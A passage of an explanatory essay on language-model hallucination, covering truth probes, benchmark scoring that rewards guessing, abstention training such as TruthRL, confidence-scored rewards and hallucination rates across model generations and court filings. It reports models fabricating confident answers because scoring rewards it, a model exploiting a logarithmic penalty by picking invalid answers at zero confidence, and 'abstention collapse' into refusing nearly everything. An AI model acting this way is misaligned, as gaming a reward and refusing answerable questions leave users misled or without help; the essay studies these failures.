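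More varied training helps. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that detectors trained on many data sets at once worked better on unfamiliar ones, and treats this as evidence that part of the signal is shared across subjects. Similarly, in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, adding arithmetic, stories and code to the training raised the score on maths word problems from 0.624 to 0.752, although neither version had trained on such problems.

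Errors that a model has learned are harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes fabrications with no basis in what the network has learned from those that follow a strong but misleading association. An invented birthday for an unknown person is the first kind. Calling Shearer British may be the second, if Marcus's explanation of that error is right. The paper finds that when a network follows a misleading association, its activity resembles genuine recall. Its activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling learned information, not whether that information is true.

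Sampling doesn't solve this problem. If the training text repeats a myth often enough, all ten answers will agree and the semantic entropy will be zero. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar warned that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic". A database filled from the same pages would repeat the myth too, but it could also give the source, which would let a reader discover the error.

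A network can also contain a signal without using it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, although its unknown-name feature could distinguish them from known ones. Sometimes the network even has the correct answer and doesn't give it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) retested a small Mistral model on trivia questions for which its most likely answer was wrong. On many of them, the model gave the correct answer at least once in repeated attempts, with little further gain after about 30. One correct answer in 30 may be luck, and a user would not know which one to believe. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model has complete knowledge of an answer by an internal measure but is very unlikely to give it even once in repeated attempts. Developers have to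 train a language model to link finding an answer with giving it, which are nearly the same step in a database.

### What would count as a record of facts

These experiments contradict Marcus's strongest claim, that a model can't distinguish truth from falsehood at all. Several independent methods predict a model's errors better than chance, and some of the signals already exist in base models. The evidence also partly meets the requirement that the signal do more than track how famous a name is, since semantic entropy and Gemma's missing-information feature both depend on the question as well as the name.

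Critics can still argue that these signals measure familiarity, consistency or recall, not truth. Those usually go with truth, but not in the cases that mislead people most. Most of the experiments also used small open models and short questions with one correct answer, so they are weak evidence about a long legal brief, where a single invented case can cause harm.

A usable record of facts would have to pass harder tests. Suppose researchers think they have found where a network stores Shearer's birthplace. Reading that part of the network should give "Los Angeles" however the user words the question. If the researchers change the stored city to Chicago, the model should then give Illinois as his birth state, and other actors' birthplaces should stay the same. Marcus's small network of 2001 failed a test of this kind when it learned that Aunt Esther had won the lottery, and fact editing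 in language models has only partly passed it. The record should also distinguish a missing fact from an unknown person, which Haiku did not do for Karpathy's papers. To match a good database, it should show where the fact came from, which none of these detectors does.

A model can hallucinate less without passing all these tests. To stop inventing birthdays, it only needs a reliable sign that the date is missing and a tendency to abstain when that sign appears. Marcus would not call that a database, and the facts could remain spread across the weights.

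## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

A sign that a fact is missing helps only if the model abstains in response, but the most popular tests of language models reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that has no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a date, and no chance if it writes "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the model is. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

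Alexander's comparison with a student who guesses fits these tests better than it fits pretraining, since they charge nothing for a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use, and nine mark every answer as either right or wrong. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real chat requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fabrication even there. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests accept "I don't know" as the right answer.

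Developers use test scores to choose their data, network designs and training methods, so a more cautious model can look worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test won't help much while the main scores still favour guessing. Their survey shows how the tests score answers, but not how strongly those scores have shaped any particular model.

### Charging for wrong answers

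Their remedy is to add a penalty and state it in the question. Each question comes with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so the model gains by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

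| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at a 30% chance | Expected score at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above a 67% chance of being right.

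Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and to do so in the mainstream tests that developers already care about. A model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure, without knowing the penalty, will do well under one scoring system and badly under another. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do well under all of them by guessing when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstaining when the penalty is high.

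Such an instruction can change the results for OpenAI's two small models. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with and without an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earned credit.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, original figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
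| gpt-5-thinking-mini, original figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guess, the newer one is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from its abstentions.

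The rerun also gives an idea of how well the model chooses when to abstain. The instruction made it answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, but it got only about 6 more right. It would have been right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it was clearly not declining at random. But more than half the answers it chose to give were still wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored below zero, which is worse than a model that never answered.

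Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The wrong-answer figures below come from subtracting published scores, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
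| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four would score lower on a leaderboard that shows only accuracy. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result is less impressive than it sounds.

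Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the penalty for an error. They would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Besides being told the penalty, a model therefore needs training that makes its willingness to answer match its chance of being right.

### The harm done by unfamiliar facts

Post-training can make a model guess more even when every training example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They collected 170 answers from the model to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then trained the model further on questions and correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

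The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the facts it already knew. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm. When they continued until the model had learned every example, accuracy on new questions fell, and it fell further when more of the examples were unknown. The model trained only on unknown facts did worst. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

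Gekhman and colleagues think that training a model on such examples teaches it to produce answers it has no basis for, including on other subjects. Training on where places are, for instance, can make it worse at saying who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Something similar happened in Marcus's 2001 network, which learned that Aunt Esther had won the lottery and then attributed the win to other people too.

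The remedy they tried was to replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". In a training set that was half unknown, the results at the early stopping point were as follows, as shares of all test questions. (The last row follows from their figures, that the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right.)

| Label on unknown facts | Right | Wrong | No answer |
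|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The model gave about 7 fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Training it for longer also no longer reduced its accuracy. The experiment tested one model on short questions, so it doesn't show how well the remedy works for a biography or a legal brief. Meta's developers still applied the lesson to Llama 3, by matching its post-training examples to what it had learned in pretraining.

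### Rewarding "I don't know"

Relabelling requires developers to work out in advance which facts the model lacks. Reinforcement learning can avoid this step by scoring the model's own answers. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

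Suppose one answer in a group of two is "I don't know" and the other is a fabrication. Under right-or-wrong scoring, both get −1, so the algorithm favors neither. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so "I don't know" scores higher than the fabrication. If the group also contains a right answer, the group's average score rises and the abstention may fall below it. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it rarely gets right.

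They tested small models from the Llama and Qwen families on four sets of factual questions. These are the closed-book averages.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, unknown facts relabelled | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
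| Qwen, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, unknown facts relabelled | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, and both models made more errors than before. This is better evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than their survey of benchmarks, because Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, not the model or the algorithm.

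TruthRL reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, and its right answers by only about one per hundred questions. However, training that scored answers only as right or wrong would have raised accuracy. Compared with that training, TruthRL produced about 6 fewer right answers per hundred questions with Llama and 10 fewer with Qwen, though it still avoided far more errors than it lost right answers. Relabelling lost many more right answers, especially with Qwen, which then answered barely one question in five.

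The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a single benchmark on which Llama also had retrieved documents. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% on the same benchmark. Without documents, about 40% of the answers Llama still gave after TruthRL were wrong, down from 62% before training but still too many to rely on it for medical advice.

A fixed reward for abstaining can also teach a model to decline almost every question, which *KARL* (2026) describes as "abstention collapse". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score highest. Making the reward smaller doesn't help, because the algorithm rescales scores within each group, and abstention keeps its advantage as long as it scores higher than a wrong answer. The model can then stop trying to answer before it has learned which questions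 it can get right.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information and sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. An earlier version of the model first attempts the question to estimate the chance of a right answer. If that chance is 30%, abstaining earns about 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. If it is 80%, abstaining earns only 0.2. The method also changes the abstention reward during training if the model starts to abstain too often or too rarely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler reward and finds that its size directly controls the trade-off. Moderate rewards for abstaining greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

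### Answers with a percentage attached

Abstention throws away a guess that might have been useful. A model could instead give its best answer with a probability and leave the decision to the reader. Damani and colleagues at MIT train models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). If q is the probability that the model states, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

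If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims to be certain earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.4. Stating 0% earns an average of 0, and stating 30% earns 0.09, the highest possible average. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, a model that states p earns p² on average, so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

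A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit. If the model honestly gives its answer a 30% chance of being right, it would earn about −0.31 on average. It could do better by deliberately giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating 0%, which earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, explains that limiting the penalty removes this loophole. In a toy task, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty chose an invalid option nearly every time, with a stated confidence of zero, and got nothing right. The model trained with the squared penalty got 34.4% right and stayed well calibrated.

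That failure shows why calibration alone is a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark that reports calibration error. A model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would get a perfect calibration score. Stated confidence protects users only if they see it and heed it, or if the application withholds answers below a certain confidence level.

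*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to abstain when their confidence is below a stated threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, wrong answers fell rapidly as the threshold rose. With the threshold at zero, the models answered everything and were about as accurate as a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, so learning to abstain need not make a model worse at the task. Errors reached zero at a threshold of 100%, but a model can also avoid all errors by refusing every question.

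### What refusals cost

Users may dislike a chatbot that declines to answer half their questions, so a company that fears losing them has a reason to let it guess. Gekhman and Wei and their colleagues graded answers against a key, which can't show how users would react. The abstention rates in these experiments probably overstate the problem, since the questions are harder than everyday ones. SimpleQA, for example, includes a question about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president. But people who work with obscure facts would often get refusals, and they are also the most exposed to fabrication.

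Checking confidence takes computation too. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested generates two answers and compares them, where an ordinary chat generates one, and semantic entropy may need ten. Training shifts much of this computation to the developer, who does it once. The amount can still be large, as the 170 answers per question in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment suggest. But recognizing a gap in knowledge can be much easier than filling it. Kalai and colleagues' plain-language companion gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

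The right threshold depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a threshold. The operator of a medical or legal service could set one for them, but a general chatbot would have to infer how much harm a wrong answer could do. *TIAR* (2026) mentions a training method by Wu and colleagues in which the user supplies a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering is again worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

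Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure can be wrong in up to one answer in ten. In practice the error rate may be higher, because no confidence threshold can filter out a falsehood that the model has learned and states with full confidence.

Training a model to abstain also doesn't give it the missing knowledge. A model that abstains when asked for Kalai's birthday still lacks the date, and TruthRL didn't raise either model's average accuracy in the closed-book tests. With documents supplied, the same training raised Llama's average from 37.7% to 44.4%, because the documents contained answers that the model could learn to use.

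### Does abstaining count as a fix?

Saying "I don't know" counts as a fix if the complaint is that models deceive people, because it removes the falsehood without having to supply the truth. The loss of right answers can be small. Compared with guessing, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave up about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. For court filings or drug doses, the harm is surely much greater.

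More refusals don't address the complaint that models can't be relied on for facts. A lawyer who needs a precedent and gets "I don't know" still has to find it somewhere else. A developer can also meet almost any error target by raising the confidence threshold for answering, without improving the model. Marcus could add that some of the missing facts were in the training data, and that a database filled from the same pages would have returned them. On this view, abstention hides a failure to retrieve facts the model was trained on.

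Both answers are reasonable, but they respond to different claims. If a model that writes one token at a time abstains on most of the facts it lacks, then text prediction does not force an assistant to fabricate. In the rerun, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. After TruthRL, the figures were about 70% for Llama and 84% for Qwen. These results don't refute the claim that errors cannot become rare enough for demanding uses, because those uses also require a model to answer most of what people ask. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 37% of the questions and was wrong on more than half of those. To answer more of them correctly, a model needs more knowledge, either in its weights or from sources it can look up.

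## Have hallucination rates fallen across model generations?

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by abstaining more. Developers have achieved both since 2025, in very different proportions. Many published hallucination rates combine the two effects. To find a trend, we need to compare several generations of models using the same questions and the same denominator. Few published figures meet all three conditions.

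### Ten months on the same test

The most useful public series comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had a language model write the questions from academic and industry sources. The benchmark's main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores zero.

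When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table shows some of the leading models at four dates. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026, so the last two rows come from a different test.

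| Date and version | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Nov 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Apr 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Apr 2026, v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Sep 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
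| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Artificial Analysis published at least two of the figures in each row. The others are calculated from those and may be off by about a point. "No answer" includes some partly correct answers. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index in September, at 44, but it was not among the three most accurate models, and its figures for the other columns can't be calculated from the index alone.

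A hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on Jackson and colleagues' list in April, with 57% of questions right and an index of 20, which means it got about 37% wrong and left about 6% unanswered. Its hallucination rate was 86%, because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't get right (37 out of 43). Since the rate leaves out correct answers, a reader who sees only that number might wrongly think that nearly nine in ten of the model's answers were false.

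The rate also falls slowly as a model learns more. Suppose OpenAI taught GPT-5.5 the answers to 20 of the 37 questions it got wrong. It would then get 77 right and 17 wrong, with 6 still unanswered. The number of wrong answers would have fallen by more than half, but the hallucination rate would still be 17 out of 23, or 74%.

Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reported a 91% hallucination rate for that model and correctly explained that this was not the share of its answers that were wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions in a test that used AA-Omniscience data. A version of Grok 4.20 did have a 22% hallucination rate in April, but that was a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so its share of all questions must have been lower.

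### Two ways to make fewer errors

Google's models improved mainly by declining to answer more often. When Artificial Analysis listed both in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and Gemini 3 Pro 56%. (The 53% in the table is Gemini 3 Pro's launch figure.) But Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 22 questions in every hundred wrong, compared with about 41 for Gemini 3 Pro at launch, and left about 23 unanswered instead of 6. Both models were tested on the original version of the test, so the comparison is close to like-for-like. It suggests that a developer can cut fabrication sharply within a few months without teaching a model many new facts.

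Anthropic's models improved mainly by getting more questions right. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose from 36% to 67% and wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%. But the share of questions left unanswered fell from 33% to 9%, and the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. Google's and Anthropic's newer models both gave fewer false answers to the same questions, but judged by the hallucination rate alone, Google's models improved and Anthropic's got worse.

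These comparisons have some weaknesses. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading for several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported a slight increase in scores, so a little of the improvement between April and September may come from the grading change. Developers could also have trained on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public at launch. The listings sometimes contain odd figures too. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, four months after giving it 48%. The 0% was probably a mistake, since the lowest rate on the April list was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

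The model with the lowest rate is not always useful. In September the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights and is tiny by current standards. A model that small can answer few expert questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

### A new version and a mistaken record

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, dropped the 600 public questions, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46. Since the model was the same, a three-point difference between versions need not mean progress.

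The rise in the best score from 44 in September to 54 in November therefore overstates or understates the real improvement by an unknown amount. It is safer to compare models on the new version alone, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 8 points more than Fable 5.1. Fable had been only one point behind the leader in September. Carbon leads because it is more cautious. It got about 9 fewer questions right per hundred than Fable, but about 17 fewer wrong. Fable would be the better choice only if a right answer did nearly twice as much good as a wrong one did harm.

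Voss reported that Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Carbon at 11% on 1 November. The lowest rate on that list was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model. Voss dates the figure to 7 November, so a later correction is possible, but Voss seems to have given Argon's rate to Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the highest net score (the new name for the index), but that is a different measure from the hallucination rate.

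We can work out roughly how Argon reached 4%. The three highest net scores were 54, 48 and 46, and Argon was not among them, so its own score was at most 46. If a is its share of right answers and 4.2% of the rest were wrong, then

a − 0.042(1 − a) ≤ 0.46

which means that a is at most about 48%. If Voss's 45% condition also applied to Argon, it got between 45% and 48% right and only about 2% wrong. It left the other half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

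Argon gave about half as many wrong answers as Carbon, but also 10 to 14 fewer right answers per hundred questions. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but a quiz team might not. Tom's Hardware reports that Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, which seems to contradict these results. But Google may have measured ordinary responses, including ones where the model had sources, whereas these results come from a closed-book test.

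Artificial Analysis now also uses the benchmark in its general ranking of models, in a way that discourages guessing. Accuracy makes up 10% of the overall score, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. If it guesses on one of those 40, a right answer adds 0.1 points to its overall score, while a wrong one raises its hallucination rate to 1 in 40 and subtracts 0.125 points. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess has more than about a 56% chance of being right. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' demand that mainstream rankings penalize errors, though they also want each question to state the penalty.

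### When OpenAI's newer models got worse

OpenAI's results show that a newer model can make more errors. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests was PersonQA, an in-house set of questions on public facts about people.

| PersonQA | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 47% | 16% | 37% |
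| o3 (April 2025) | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 36% | 48% | 16% |

(OpenAI gave the first two columns. The last assumes that it measured both as shares of all questions.)

OpenAI attributed o3's higher hallucination rate to the model making more claims overall, which produces more correct claims and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. Per hundred questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did about as well as o1 on the questions o1 had answered, it got roughly 41% of the additional ones right. That is consistent with o3 answering questions that o1 had sensibly declined. For o4-mini, OpenAI pointed out that smaller models know less about the world. It also said it needed more research to understand the results.

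Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, hypothesized that the reinforcement learning used to train these models might amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces. This fits Wei and colleagues' later finding that a right-or-wrong reward makes small models guess instead of abstaining. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training to show whether the same thing happened there.

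The next generation, GPT-5, reversed the trend. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for the model reported tests on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The reasoning version made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22% for o3. For the versions that answer without long reasoning, the share fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for GPT-5. The models could browse the web in this test, so it doesn't measure only what they remember. But OpenAI also reported that on requests for long factual answers, the reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing.

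Three months later, GPT-5 did badly on AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate over three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. The launch announcement gives Haiku's rate as both 26% and 28%, so GPT-5's must have been around 80% or higher. The two results are compatible because most ordinary conversations are about things a large model has learned well, while a test that searches for gaps in its knowledge measures what it does when it hasn't learned something.

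Later figures for OpenAI's models don't continue the PersonQA series or the series for ChatGPT conversations. The Next Web reported a fall for GPT-6 Astra but didn't state the baseline, and gpt-5-thinking-mini had a lower error rate on SimpleQA mostly because it declined to answer more often.

### Anthropic and Google on their own models

Anthropic has reported a similar trade-off since at least November 2023, when it announced that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 on difficult factual questions. In one of its examples, a question about the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, admitting uncertainty was better than wrongly answering Montero. Anthropic said Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely to decline to answer than to give incorrect information, so much of the improvement came from abstention.

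Progress in this direction has not been steady either, since Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5. A company that finds its model too reluctant to answer may deliberately accept some more errors. Outsiders may mistake this for a loss of reliability when it is partly a product decision.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions answered from memory, and 55% lower with search. No model it evaluated reached an overall accuracy of 70%. These scores measure accuracy, so the "error rate" probably includes unanswered questions. On AA-Omniscience, both models had hallucination rates of roughly 80% or more. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, but it was still very likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Google's error rate would not have shown this.

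All three companies chose which tests to publish, and outsiders can't repeat many of them. The PersonQA result is the most convincing, partly because it was embarrassing to OpenAI. The drop in hallucination rate reported for GPT-5 deserves more caution, but it is large enough that the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Summaries of a supplied document

In the tests so far, most errors occur because the model lacks the relevant facts. Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a test in which the model has all the facts it needs. Each model must summarize a document using only the information in it. A second model checks whether the summary includes anything the document doesn't support. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail this check.

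Vectara's first ranking, in November 2023, put the hallucination rate at 3% for GPT-4 and 27% for one of Google's PaLM chat models. By October 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was at 0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vectara updated its checking model in between, which affects the exact figures, but the drop for Google's models is too large for the update to be the main explanation.

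Vectara replaced the documents in late 2025. The old set had about a thousand short texts, mostly news, and the best models made almost no errors on it that the test could detect. The new set has several thousand texts, including much longer ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Voss reports July 2026 hallucination rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for a Mistral model and 7% for GPT-5.4.

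The hallucination rate for Google's Flash models rose from 0.7% in the old results to 3.3% in the new ones, but the change in documents may account for the entire increase. A longer document contains more details for a model to confuse, and a legal or medical text is harder to paraphrase without changing its meaning. The older results show that models got much better at summarizing short news articles, which the newer results show was an easy version of the task. There aren't yet enough of the newer results to show a trend.

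Marcus also cited errors of this kind in his argument, from a test in which models hallucinated about CNN articles that were in the prompt. Hallucination rates fell on Vectara's original set, which suggests that such errors are not a fixed property of language models, although the two tests used different tasks and their results can't be compared directly.

### Easy questions, asked again

A hard closed-book test is a poor guide to how often a model gets simple things wrong. Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) instead uses 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four closely related variants. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

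Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. Given several tries, these five could get at least one correct answer in every group. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related variants. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

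Some of this gap is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The result still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task, because a process that runs thousands of times will make many errors even at a 3% error rate.

Images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. When a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, it presents a plausible false statement as fact, which fits the definition of a hallucination. But the correct answer is in the picture, and neither a database of facts nor more training on rarely mentioned birthdays would help. Including these errors in a general hallucination rate would overstate the problem with facts.

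The choice of prompts also affects the scores. In May and June 2026 Kelly and colleagues tried each initial prompt four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. The set is therefore harder than a random sample of easy questions. But if a model failed a prompt once by bad luck, even that model will probably answer it correctly next time, so the high scores of the best models don't necessarily show rapid progress since then. The benchmark has no earlier results to compare with, so it can't show whether consistency has improved.

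### Invented cases in court

Court filings with made-up citations are among the best-documented harms of hallucination. According to Voss, an unnamed public tracker had listed 1,598 US cases involving them by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Voss also mentions that the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government because the report contained invented academic references.

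The eightfold increase is in a running total, which can't fall however good the models become, so it isn't strong evidence that models are getting worse. The relevant number is the roughly 1,400 cases added in a year. To turn that into a rate, we would need to know how many filings lawyers drafted with a chatbot, and nobody has that figure. If lawyers' use of chatbots grew as fast as the number of cases, the count would have risen in the same way with no change in the models.

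Detection has probably improved too. Judges and opposing lawyers who have heard about fake citations are more likely to look for them, so some of the new cases might have gone unnoticed before. Lawyers also don't all use the newest models, and a filing may come from a free chatbot two generations old.

The count still provides evidence that a benchmark can't, because each of these filings got past a lawyer whose job included checking the citations. This fits Bender's prediction that the remaining errors will be hard to notice.

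### What hard tests and easy tests hide

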